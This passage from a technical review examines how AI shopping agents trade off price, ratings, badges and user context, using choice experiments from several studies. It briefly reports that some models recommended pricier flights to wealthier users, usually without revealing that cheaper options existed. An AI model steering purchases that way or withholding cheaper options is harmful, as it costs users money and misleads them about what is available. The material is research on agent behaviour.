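| Attribute | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| ln(number of reviews) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

The standard errors are all below 6 per cent of the estimates. For a product with a small share of purchases, a 1 per cent price rise would cut Claude Sonnet 4's purchases of it by about 1.6 per cent, which is similar to estimates for human shoppers. The rating weights look large because they are for a full star. An extra tenth of a star would raise a product's share from 10 per cent to 15.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 20.3 per cent with GPT-4.1.

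### Turning weights into money

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 to a product's score. Its value in money is the price rise that would exactly cancel this gain. Multiplying the price by λ changes the score by −1.623 × ln λ, so

1.060 − 1.623 × ln λ = 0

ln λ = 1.060 / 1.623 = 0.653

λ = exp(0.653) = 1.92

The badge therefore offsets a price increase of about 92 per cent. The model would find a lamp with the badge at $38.40 as attractive as the same lamp without it at $20. The top row adds 1.224, which offsets a price increase of exp(1.224/1.623) − 1, or 113 per cent. For GPT-4.1, the badge adds 0.802 and the price weight is −1.612, so the badge offsets an increase of exp(0.802/1.612) − 1, or 64 per cent.

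| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +112.6% | +91.2% | +17.0% |
| Overall Pick badge | +92.2% | +64.5% | +137.8% |
| Extra 0.1 stars | +35.4% | +67.3% | +27.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19.4% | +37.4% | +17.2% |
| Sponsored tag | −8.0% | −14.3% | −11.3% |

The larger figures are rough. If the errors in the two weights are unrelated, the 95 per cent interval for Claude Sonnet 4's badge runs from about 72 to 115 per cent. The experiment also raised only about one price in 70 by 92 per cent or more, so the estimate depends on the formula holding for increases that were rare in the data. The value of a tenth of a star is more reliable, because price changes of that size were common.

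### Why a larger weight may not mean a stronger preference

The conditional logit measures every weight relative to the random term, so an agent that chooses less randomly than another will have larger weights on every attribute, even if both make the same trade-offs.

Suppose two agents both treat half a star as worth a dollar. For one pair of cartons, the first agent gives the better carton a score advantage of 0.5 and buys it 62 per cent of the time. The second agent is more consistent and buys it 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of 1, so all its estimated weights will be twice as large. Someone who compared only the price weights would conclude that the second agent cares twice as much about money. Dividing the rating weight by the price weight removes the difference, because the randomness in an agent's choices scales both weights by the same factor.

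"Random" here means anything the formula does not capture. A model that gives the same answer every time can still look random if its answers depend little on the listed attributes.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) shows the effect clearly. It had 28 models choose between New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, showing the options in two orders. Five models chose the first option at least 88 per cent of the time, so the paper does not estimate their preferences. Among the other 23, models with large price weights tended to have large weights on review scores (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the two weights was almost unrelated to how decisively a model chose.

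Kireyev converted these ratios into dollars at a nightly rate of $250. One extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth $107 to GPT-5.4, $222 to GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 to GPT-5.4 Nano, so even models from the same family made different trade-offs. Across models with reliable estimates, the values ranged from $68 to $1,071. These differences affected spending. On the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini averaged $393.

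The highest values make sense only for small differences in review scores. Phi-4 Mini's $1,071 is better read as $107 for a tenth of a point, because the underlying formula implies that a full point would justify paying more than 70 times the price. Kireyev also found that changing the task format changed the dollar values but not the ranking of the models he retested.

In the ACES results, Claude Sonnet 4 made different trade-offs when it received the products as a text list instead of a screenshot. With the list, its price weight was 1.6 times as large, its rating weight twice as large and its badge weight 2.4 times as large. If its choices had only become less random, all three weights would have grown by the same factor. The badge offset a price increase of about 168 per cent in the text list (exp(2.538/2.575) − 1), compared with 92 per cent in the screenshot.

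Ratios also become meaningless when the agent hardly responds to the attributes. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, gave Qwen3.5 models the roles of patients, physicians and operations staff. The models chose between ways of running an emergency department that traded shorter waits against longer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. These attributes helped predict new choices in only two of the six combinations of model and role, after the researchers accounted for the order of the options. For the other four, the ratio of the two weights can still be calculated, but it could be little more than noise.

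### Paying extra for a view

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) applied the method to hotel rooms. They combined seven attributes from a 2015 survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel into 480 possible rooms, which they paired at random to make 240 choices. They wrote in the prompt that the user relied on the assistant to make all decisions, and gave no information about the user's tastes.

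This formula uses the price in dollars, not its logarithm, so dividing a feature's weight by the price weight gives the feature's value directly in money. The table shows these values in Hong Kong dollars (HK$100 is about US$13), with results from the survey of guests for comparison.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
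| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than the guests did, and valued the club and refunds more. The raw weights alone would have been misleading about which model valued the club most. Gemini's weight on the club was five times Llama's (9.94 against 1.94), but its price weight was 11 times Llama's, so it would pay less than half as much for the club.

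The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so prices differed by at most HK$1,600. Llama's values for the club and for refunds are both above this, so the model would probably seldom give up either feature for any saving on offer. The experiment could not measure how much more it would have paid.

Some estimates were also unstable. Swapping options A and B raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365 and cut Llama's from HK$511 to HK$193. Gemini's changed only from HK$264 to HK$241. The researchers left out several smaller models, including one that always took the first option, because their choices did not give interpretable values.

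The way the hotel's features were described also affected how much the agents valued them. The original prompt mentioned that the club included breakfast and evening cocktails. When the researchers removed this, the value of access fell by almost half on average. Adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. Reusens and colleagues treat this as a way for hotels to manipulate agents. That is plausible for the boats, but a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that may not, so part of the change could be a sensible response to information.

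### When the user's situation changes the price

Information about the user moved the estimates much further. When the prompt included three past choices of the more expensive room by the user, the value of club access rose between six and ten times. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's value for club access reached HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room.

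The HK$92,562 figure for breakfast and cocktails comes from dividing by a price weight close to zero. It suggests that Gemini had almost stopped considering price, which the prompt more or less encouraged, but it doesn't show that Gemini would spend that much.

For a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. The logit then has no finite solution, a problem called perfect separation, because a more negative price weight always makes the recorded choices more probable. When the researchers gave the business traveller a history of choosing expensive rooms, the price weight became positive, meaning that a higher price made Gemini more likely to choose a room.

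*Cash or Comfort?* (2025), an earlier paper, also found irregular trade-offs. Six models decided whether a user should accept an inconvenience in return for money, and the researchers concluded that the answers were too irregular to trust fully.

A change in context can alter an agent's choices without altering its exchange rate between attributes in the expected way. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a chef's knife. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat, and others as a practical errand such as a routine replacement. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was presented as a treat.

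If context affects models as it is thought to affect people, a buyer shopping for a treat should care less about price and more about quality. The researchers tested this in ten models by varying price and quality separately. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes, and 12 per cent showed the reverse of both. Many prompts therefore made the premium product more attractive without shifting the weights on price and quality as the theory predicts.

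The study also bears on the claim that agents are frugal by default. When the prompt said only that the user needed the product, the rate at which models chose the premium version was much closer to the rate for treats than to the rate for practical purchases. Sun and colleagues describe this default as leaning towards premium. Their products had no brand names or star ratings, though, and a description of better materials may be more persuasive when models have little other information.

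### Smooth weights and sudden switches

The logit formula assumes that a larger advantage always counts for more, so a 20 per cent discount should make up for a bigger gap in ratings than a 10 per cent discount. Some agents appear to respond in a more all-or-nothing way.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports that widening a price gap had little additional effect on agents' choices, and suggests that agents turn to price only when ratings are equal.

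Fixed weights roughly explained GPT-5's response to nudges in the same experiments, but they explain its response to price less well. If the higher-rated product was the cheaper one in half the original pairs, GPT-5's results imply that being cheaper added about 0.9 to a product's score, less than half the 2.3 estimated from pairs with equal ratings. Averaging across pairs may explain part of the gap. When ratings are very different, price would rarely sway even an agent that weighs everything, so including those pairs would make the price weight look smaller than it is.

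In one ACES test, Allouah and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a choice of eight products that were identical except that one was 1 per cent cheaper. The model's price weight of −1.623 implied that it would choose the cheaper product 12.7 per cent of the time, barely more than the 12.5 per cent expected by chance, but it did so 99.5 per cent of the time.

This result shows that the random term can be much smaller on a simple page than on a realistic one. The price weight from the main experiment would predict choices on this page badly, and a weight estimated from this page would greatly exaggerate the model's response to price in an ordinary shop. The result doesn't prove that the model uses a rule, because any careful buyer who even slightly dislikes high prices would take the cheaper of two identical products.

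Kireyev's hotel results look smoother. Of the 21 models that clearly preferred lower prices, ten fitted a formula in which each dollar counts the same, ten fitted one in which each percentage counts the same, and one fitted both about equally well. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B instead ignored price up to about $200 and then began to avoid more expensive rooms. Even the smooth curves are not conclusive, because an agent that took the cheaper room most of the time could produce one. The less a room costs, the more likely it is to be the cheaper of the two.

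### A rule that looks like a set of weights

Psychologists call a rule such as "rating first, then price" lexicographic, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a well-known version called take-the-best. The chooser checks attributes from most to least informative and stops at the first one on which the options differ, ignoring the size of the difference and any remaining attributes.

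A related rule, the lexicographic semiorder, ignores differences that are too small to notice. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) defines the rule with a threshold for each attribute. If the threshold for ratings is 0.2 stars, an agent following the rule would treat 4.5 and 4.4 as equal and go on to compare prices.

In a conjoint experiment, this kind of rule can easily look like a set of weights. Suppose an agent sees pairs of cartons, each randomly assigned a rating of 4.0 or 4.5 stars and a price of $4 or $5. It takes the higher-rated carton, or the cheaper one if the ratings are equal. If the prices are equal too, it picks at random.

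Cartons with 4.5 stars win 75 per cent of the time and those with 4.0 stars win 25 per cent, a difference of 50 percentage points. Cartons at $4 win 62.5 per cent of the time and those at $5 win 37.5 per cent, a difference of 25 percentage points. Each difference is an average marginal component effect, which is the effect of changing one attribute, averaged over all combinations of the others.

No discount would make up for a lower rating with this agent. But an agent that weighed rating against price, and valued half a star at $1.50, would make exactly the same choices in this experiment. So these choices don't show that half a star matters twice as much to the agent as a dollar, or that a discount of more than $2 would make up for a lower rating.

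Fitting a conditional logit does not solve the problem. If the rule-following agent picks at random in a tenth of runs, the fitted weights are about 3.7 for half a star and 2.0 for a dollar, which makes half a star worth about $1.90. For a choice between a 4.5-star carton at $5 and a 4.0-star carton at $2, the fitted formula predicts that the agent will buy the cheaper one 90 per cent of the time, but it will do so 5 per cent of the time.

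Research on simulating people gives a real example of averages hiding trade-offs. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published political science experiments with five models in place of the original participants. Each model received a participant's demographic details and the same options the participant had seen, such as immigrants with different skills and countries of origin.

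In every experiment, the models selected each attribute level about as often as people did, by the researchers' standard. They often got the direction of an attribute's effect right, but usually not its size. In three of the six studies, the combinations of attributes that every model chose differed clearly from people's. No model predicted individual choices well enough in any study where the researchers could test this. The researchers point out that a model can get the average preference for skilled immigrants right and still miss how people trade skill against country of origin.

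Matching the averages was also fairly easy. The researchers compared how often people and models chose each attribute level, and counted a score below 0.3 as a match. In a simple paired design, two choosers with completely opposite preferences on a two-level attribute would score only 0.37.

### Choices that would expose the rule

To tell whether an agent follows a rule or weighs the attributes, the experimenter needs choices in which a large advantage on one attribute competes with a small advantage on another. Random designs may contain few such choices, so it is better to build them deliberately, as a series in which the gap between the options grows on one attribute and stays fixed on the other.

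| Series of choices | An agent that weighs both | Rating first, then price | Rating first, ignoring gaps below 0.2 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars at $5 against 4.2 stars at $4.50, $3, $1 and so on | Switches to the cheaper carton at some price | Never switches | Never switches |
| 4.5 stars at $5 against 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.5 stars at $4 | Switches once the rating gap is worth less than $1 | Switches only at 4.5 | Switches at 4.4 |
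| The same ratings, with the cheaper carton at $2 | Switches at a lower rating than before | Still switches only at 4.5 | Still switches at 4.4 |

The last row is the most useful for telling whether an agent weighs the attributes against each other or uses a threshold. Either kind of agent may accept a slightly lower rating to get a discount, but only one that weighs the attributes will accept a larger drop in rating when the discount grows.

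The prices must stay believable, since an agent may avoid milk at $1 because it suspects an error or a catch. The experimenter should also look at each choice separately, because an average across the series could hide the switch.

Buecheler and colleagues used much the same structure when they raised the prices of products with sales messages. GPT-4o eventually stopped choosing the best-seller as its price rose, so it was not following a rule that always put the best-seller claim ahead of price. Running the same series with a higher rating in place of the claim would directly test the rule "rating first, then price."

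## Varying how much the user says

In Reusens and colleagues' hotel experiment, Gemini almost stopped considering price once the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, even though the hotel on offer was the same. An experimenter can test such effects systematically by keeping the page fixed and varying only how much the instruction says about what the user wants.

### From silence to a hard limit

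On the milk page, carton A costs $3.29, B costs $3.79 and C costs $5.49. The instructions might look like this:

| Instruction | Example | What it leaves to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | "Buy milk" | Which attributes matter, and how much |
| Vague | "Buy milk that's good value" | What counts as good value |
| Named priority | "Buy milk. A low price matters most to me" | How much quality to give up for a lower price |
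| Hard limit | "Buy milk for under $4" | The choice between A and B |

The agent's choice under the silent instruction is its default preference, and the later rows show how much the user has to say to change it. Part of that default may remain even under a hard limit, since the agent in the last row still has to choose between A and B. A limit of $3.50 would rule out B, so it would test only whether the agent follows instructions.

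Agents are good at following specific requirements. When Allouah and colleagues added a budget, a colour or a brand to the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never broke the requirement. The effect of vague wording is less predictable. In Search Engine Journal's test, agents asked to find "the best value" bought the fake deal nearly three times as often as agents given no preference.

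Benchmarks also vary the detail in a request, usually to measure something other than default preferences. *AgenticShop* (2026) sorts requests by specificity, from an exact product name to a vague interest in a category. *ChatShop* (2024) cut each of 1,500 detailed shopping instructions down to the type of item. The simulated shopper still had one exact product in mind, and the agent had to find it by asking questions, so the design measures how well an agent uncovers a hidden preference. A test of default preferences has no hidden product, so the experimenter can't mark any choice as wrong.

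### One sentence about the user

The main experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* gave no information about the user's tastes. In a further experiment on six models, the prompt included a description of the user, usually a single sentence.

| Attribute | To make it matter less | To make it matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "The user doesn't put much stock in what other customers think" | "The user values highly-rated products" |
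| Price | "The user is willing to pay more for a better product" | "The user is on a tight budget" |
| Expert recommendation | "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts" | "The user highly values recommendations from experts" |

When the user distrusted experts, a recommendation had almost no effect and occasionally made agents less likely to choose the product, while price and rating still strongly affected their choices. When the user valued experts, agents chose the recommended product nearly every time and paid little attention to price or rating. Profile sentences about price and rating had similar effects. Cherep and colleagues compare the profiles to switches that reorganise an agent's priorities rather than finely adjust them.

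So the agents' strong response to nudges was only a default, and one sentence could override it. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study, by contrast, agents often named Sarah's values and then did something generic. The difference may be that the product pages displayed ratings, prices and recommendations, whereas an agent choosing a café for someone who values tradition has to work out which café is traditional.

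An agent that learns only one thing about a user has some reason to treat it as decisive, because people tend to mention what matters to them. Adding a control sentence about something irrelevant, such as the name of the user's street, would show how much agents respond to any added detail.

### Adding "The user is price sensitive"

The ACES prompt that mentioned price used a similar sentence: "The user is price sensitive." Allouah and colleagues call this a prompt to prioritise price, but the sentence only describes the user. They added it to the prompt that told the agent to ignore position, so "before" in the table refers to that version.

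| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price weight, before | −1.762 | −1.750 | −2.035 |
| Price weight, after | −5.644 | −9.243 | −6.612 |
| Overall Pick weight, before | 0.686 | 0.582 | 1.482 |
| Overall Pick weight, after | −0.010 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Price rise the badge offsets, before | 48% | 39% | 107% |
| Price rise the badge offsets, after | 0% | 1% | 4% |

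For Claude Sonnet 4, a 10 per cent price cut raised a product's odds of selection by 20 per cent before the change and by 81 per cent after it. For GPT-4.1, the increase went from 20 to 165 per cent.

The weight on ratings fell by between half and three quarters, so the models were making different trade-offs and not just choosing more consistently.

Allouah and colleagues measure the fall in the badge's influence by comparing the price prompt with the original default prompt, which makes the fall look larger. About a third of it occurred when the instruction to ignore position was added. In the same passage, agents were told to judge products on their titles, prices, ratings, reviews "and perhaps tags", and the word "perhaps" may have led them to discount the badge.

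These results suggest another possible explanation for the switches in ABxLab. Suppose two products are identical except that one is 30 per cent cheaper. With the weights in the table, GPT-4.1 would choose the cheaper one 65 per cent of the time without the sentence and 96 per cent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share would rise from 65 to 88 per cent. A larger weight can therefore look like a switch in a test with two products. An experimenter could tell them apart by varying the strength of the statement, from "the user cares a little about price" to "the user cares about nothing but price". The weight estimated at each strength should rise in steps if the statement adjusts a weight, but jump if it triggers a switch.

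### When looking costs money

An agent can also fail to buy the best-value product because it never collected the information it needed. Wadi and Ma tested this in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, in a working paper revised in October 2026. According to Market Business News, eight models chose between coffee products and had to request details such as price and package weight separately. The goal was either specific (the lowest price per unit of weight) or vaguer. Each request was either free or cost a simulated $10.

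| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

The figures are the average share of sessions in which a model chose the coffee with the lowest unit price. The cost reduced that share by 60 percentage points under the vague goal and by 11 under the specific one. The difference is also large when measured in odds, which fell by a factor of about 20 under the vague goal and about three under the specific one.

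When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, models often skipped the package weight and the cents part of the price. Without the weight, they couldn't compare unit prices. The record of requests shows that the models had stopped checking this information, which could look like indifference to value from the purchases alone. Splitting dollars from cents is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in one field. In that version, models could still skip the weight.

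The agents may not have made a mistake. If the user had to pay the $10, spending it to save a dollar on coffee would be a bad deal, and the 29 per cent would look more sensible than the 83. The specific goal may have led agents to pursue the lowest unit price at a cost that no shopper would accept. Either way, the vague goal gave agents more freedom to decide what was worth checking, and the cost of checking then strongly influenced what they bought.

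### Personal data the user didn't mention

A short request can come with a lot of background if the agent has access to the user's email or profile. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested how such background affects recommendations, using 325,000 runs on 13 models. They created 32 fictional users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. Each of these five attributes had two levels and the users covered every combination, so each of the 16 wealthy users had a poorer counterpart who matched in every other respect.

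In the flight task, agents searched a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five. The request was "Find me a flight", "Find the cheapest", "Most comfortable" or "Under $200". The outcome was the average price of the five recommended flights. The other tasks covered health insurance and graduate programmes.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where the researchers had reliable data. For flights, the gap between wealthy and poorer users depended on the model and the request:

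| Model | Average gap over the four requests | Gap for "Find the cheapest" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $21 |

Asking for the cheapest flight removed most of the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The numerical limit worked better, bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can comfortably afford, which is harder to do with "under $200".

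The average price of five recommendations doesn't show which flight the agent would have bought. An agent could list the $91 flight first and add four alternatives averaging about $397, and the mean would still be $336. The researchers report that models usually offered the more expensive flight without revealing that a cheaper one existed, which is evidence against this possibility. Reporting the price of the top recommendation separately would show how much a user would lose by accepting it.

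The models' knowledge of the user's finances caused most of the gap. When the profile tool did not return financial details, the flight gap was between −$11 and $17 for every model. Models could also infer wealth from emails. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 when it could open only two messages, but no model had a detectable gap when it could see only the subject lines.

Under the open request, agents' recommendations were 35.9 percentile points higher in the price range for wealthy users than for users they knew nothing about, but only 2.4 points lower for poorer users. The default for an unknown user was therefore close to what the agents recommended to a poorer one. Agents may assume a modest budget unless they learn otherwise, or their recommendations for unknown users may already have been so cheap that they had little room to fall.

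The wording of a request can carry information about the person who wrote it. In *Agentic Interactions*, users' gender and personality helped predict outcomes, although the agents had no access to those characteristics. Users also varied in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue what they want. Researchers' prompts are probably more uniform than users' prompts, so experiments that rely on them may miss some of this variation.

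### Whose taste is the default?

Experimenters have used different prompts to elicit agents' default preferences. Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave their agents only the task. Cherep and colleagues asked for "the best product", and Halimeh and colleagues asked agents to "select your preferred product" for a meal with friends. Allouah and colleagues asked for what would suit a typical person and told the agent to explain any assumptions it made about the user's needs.

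That last prompt requires the agent to make a prediction about people. An agent that buys cheap milk in response may believe that most shoppers want cheap milk, without itself preferring low prices. Even a fairly uncertain guess could produce a choice share of 100 per cent. Suppose an agent thinks that 70 per cent of shoppers would be happiest with carton A and 30 per cent with carton C. It has the best chance of pleasing an unknown shopper if it buys A every time.

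The two possibilities can be written as parts of one score:

U_j = Σ_t p_t · u_t(j) + v_j

Here *p_t* is the probability the agent assigns to the user being of type *t*, *u_t(j)* is how much that type would like option *j*, and *v_j* is the agent's own leaning toward that option. An experiment with a single instruction can measure only the total. Telling the agent more about the user changes the probabilities but should not change *v_j*. If every type of user likes all the options equally, the part that depends on the user is the same for each option and cancels out, so any remaining preference must come from *v_j*.

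*Et Tu, Brute?* shows that an agent's beliefs about the user strongly affect its choices, since the flights and requests were the same for rich and poor users. It doesn't show that *v_j* is zero, because an agent could adjust for the user's wealth and still favour cheap flights overall.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) instead varied how much expected payoff an agent lost by following human tastes. ChatGPT and Qwen could choose a safe option that came either in a currency people tend to prefer or in another one. When following the human preference did not lower the expected payoff, 37.5 per cent of the agents followed it, compared with 17.0 per cent when doing so halved the payoff. Some of the models' choices therefore seem to copy what people like, and most of that copying stops when it lowers the payoff substantially. The study used gambles, though, and an agent buying milk for a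 person has a better reason to consider human tastes.

### Telling the agent that the user is unusual

To tell a guess from a leaning, the experimenter could add different sentences to "Buy milk". The predictions below assume that the cartons are in random order and that A no longer has its discount label.

| Added sentence | If A is a guess about the user | If the agent leans towards low prices |
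|---|---|---|
| "Choose what would suit a typical shopper" | A | A |
| "I'm a typical shopper here, and most of us buy organic" | C | A more often than a pure guess would predict |
| "My taste in milk is unusual" | A less often, or a question | A |
| "I'd be equally happy with any of them, and a voucher covers the full price" | No pattern by price | A |

The voucher matters because "I don't mind which" often means "don't spend much". With a voucher, the user pays the same for every carton. An agent that still tends to choose the cheapest might be trying to save money for whoever issued the voucher, so it would help to vary who pays. The business traveller result suggests that Gemini had considered price mainly to save the user money, although the description of the traveller may also have implied a taste for comfort.

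An indifferent agent still has to pick something, and it might always pick the same carton. The experimenter should therefore use many products and check whether the choices favour low prices across all of them.

The sentence about unusual taste also has a weakness, because it doesn't specify how the user differs from other people, and an agent might take it as a hint to buy the organic milk. It would be better to use a page where the typical choice is expensive. Suppose a model, when asked separately, predicts that most people buy a famous brand of ketchup that costs more than the shop's own. If it then buys the famous brand for a typical shopper but the shop's own for a user who is indifferent and has a voucher, its choices fit a preference for low prices that its guess about typical shoppers had hidden.

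Some agents may have no preferences separate from their guesses about what users want, because their training rewarded them for pleasing users. Their defaults could still be stable, and a stable belief that people want cheap things is also a model prior. The difference between a preference and a guess matters to users because an agent should revise a guess when it gets better information. Gemini 2.5 Flash's response to "Find the cheapest" shows that an agent can fail to do this even when the information is explicit.

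Most of these experiments require the agent to choose, whereas a good human assistant who heard "my taste in milk is unusual" would ask what that meant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) lets a shopping agent ask. Its prompt has the agent rate how much the request leaves open, and describes the middle of the scale as "guessing on their behalf". In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent has to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that can meet a deadline the user never stated. The agent can find the deadline by searching the user's documents or by asking the user.

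The experimenter could add a button to the milk test for asking the user questions, and record how often the agent uses it under each instruction. Frequent questions after "Buy milk" would suggest that the agent treats its default as a guess. But an agent that asks every time leaves no purchases to analyse, so in some runs the experimenter would have to tell it that the user can't reply.

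## Comparing models, versions and repeated runs

If the experimenter fixes the page and the instruction, the agent's choice can vary only with the model and the decoding seed. If one model told to "buy milk" nearly always buys carton A and another nearly always buys carton C, the difference must come from the models. If a single model buys A in 60 runs and C in 40, the difference between those runs comes from the seed.

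Comparing two models works only if both receive the same input, including any hidden instructions, and run at comparable settings, since Wadi and Ma found that position effects depend on reasoning effort.

Consumer services are harder to compare. *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, a study of 132 shopping queries by the company Amplifying, reports that Google AI Mode and ChatGPT agreed only 47 per cent of the time. But Google draws on its own product database, so the two services may have been choosing from different products.

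Even on identical products, 47 per cent agreement between two models might not mean that their preferences differ. If each model chooses laptop A in 60 per cent of runs and laptop B in 40 per cent, a run of one will match a run of the other only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Experimenters should therefore compare the agreement between models with the agreement between repeated runs of each model.

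Agreement between models is also ambiguous, because they may share a prior from similar training data or all be following the same discount label.

### Five sources of variation

Statisticians divide the variation in a set of results into variance components, one for each thing that changed. For a web agent, the main ones are these:

| Component | What the experimenter varies | What a large component means |
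|---|---|---|
| Run | Only the decoding seed | The agent has no firm favourite on that page |
| Page | Products, prices and layout | The choice depends on what is on offer and how the page presents it |
| Wording | Phrasings with the same meaning | The result is partly a result about the prompt |
| Version | Releases of one model | The finding may not survive an update |
| Model | Models from different families or of different sizes | Models bring different tendencies to the same page |

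An experiment can separate two sources of variation only if it varies them separately. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026), which records the products that AI models recommend, uses six wordings of each question. For payment services, five models chose Stripe under all six wordings, while Meta's Muse chose it under only one. If Muse answered each wording once, the differences between its answers could come from the wording or from random sampling. Collecting several answers to each wording would help distinguish the two.

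A cue's effect can also depend on the model. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite a mousepad's title using only the product's real features. The mousepad's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 did the shopping, 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Gemini increase could be due to chance. An average over the three models would not describe any of them well.

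### Choice shares in ACES

To measure choice shares, Allouah and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each model in each of the eight ACES categories, shuffling the products each time but keeping prices, ratings and descriptions fixed. The Fitbit Inspire made up about 45 per cent of one model's fitness-watch purchases and about 25 per cent of those by each of the other two. The 95 per cent interval around that 20-point gap runs from about 16 to 24 points, so random variation between trials can't explain the gap.

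The models often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some others. If one model did most of the buying in a shop, the choice of model could determine which sellers survived. The researchers' later poster, which names three newer models, again reports that models choose differently and that purchases may concentrate on a few products.

### When the model changes under the same name

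While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with the new version, using the same products. The best-selling office lamp changed from a TORCHSTAR to a SUNMORY, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa's share of its category fell by 25.1 percentage points, and the Kenmore washing machine's fell by 25.6.

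The new version made roughly 490 purchases per category, and the old one made about twice as many. With samples of that size, chance would rarely change a product's share by more than five or six percentage points. But these examples are large swings among 64 products, so the typical product's share probably changed less.

The preference between rows changed too, from slightly favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. With eight identical products, the fitted weights imply that the preview version would make 48 per cent of its purchases from the top row and its replacement 64 per cent.

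A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues ran their main experiment in August 2025 and again in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the implied top-row share rose from 58 to 66 per cent. That change was half as large as the one between the two versions. An experimenter who tests one model in August and another in September should therefore rerun the first model on some of the August pages in September to check that it still behaves the same way.

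Successive versions of a model do not always change in one direction. In one ACES test, eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the better-rated listing 57 per cent of the time, Sonnet 3.7 7 per cent and Sonnet 4 29 per cent. When one listing was instead 1 per cent cheaper, the failure rate fell with each version, from 64 to 21 to 0.5 per cent. A comparison of only the last two versions would have shown the newer one choosing the cheaper listing more often but the better-rated listing less often.

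### Three Claude models and one catalogue

The models in the ACES share experiment came from three companies. In another trade-press test from November 2026, Search Engine Journal compared three models from one company: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The author searched Shopify's product catalogue once for each of six items, including coffee beans, backpacks and running shoes, and saved the top 20 results. Each model then chose from the same saved list 50 times, given only the search words as its request.

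| Model | Average share of picks for its favourite product | Picks of the catalogue's first result | Reasons calling the choice "safe" or "safest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 8% | 1 of 300 |
| Sonnet 5 | 94% | 0% | 11 of 300 |
| Opus 5 | 89% | 20% | 222 of 300 |

Exactly two of the three models shared a favourite on each of the six searches. Haiku and Sonnet agreed on three searches, Sonnet and Opus on two, and Haiku and Opus on one. The article presents the lack of a unanimous favourite as disagreement, but these counts also show considerable agreement. If three shoppers each picked at random from 20 products, two of them would match only about 15 per cent of the time. On three searches, the third model's favourite was a different product from the same brand.

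The models' stated reasons may help explain why their choices differed. Haiku and Sonnet often cited the number of reviews, and both favoured the most-reviewed backpack, coffee beans and water bottle. The catalogue listed 447,221 reviews for that water bottle, while the store's own page showed 6,537. Haiku picked it 45 times out of 50 and Sonnet 39 times. Opus always picked another bottle, which it called the safest default.

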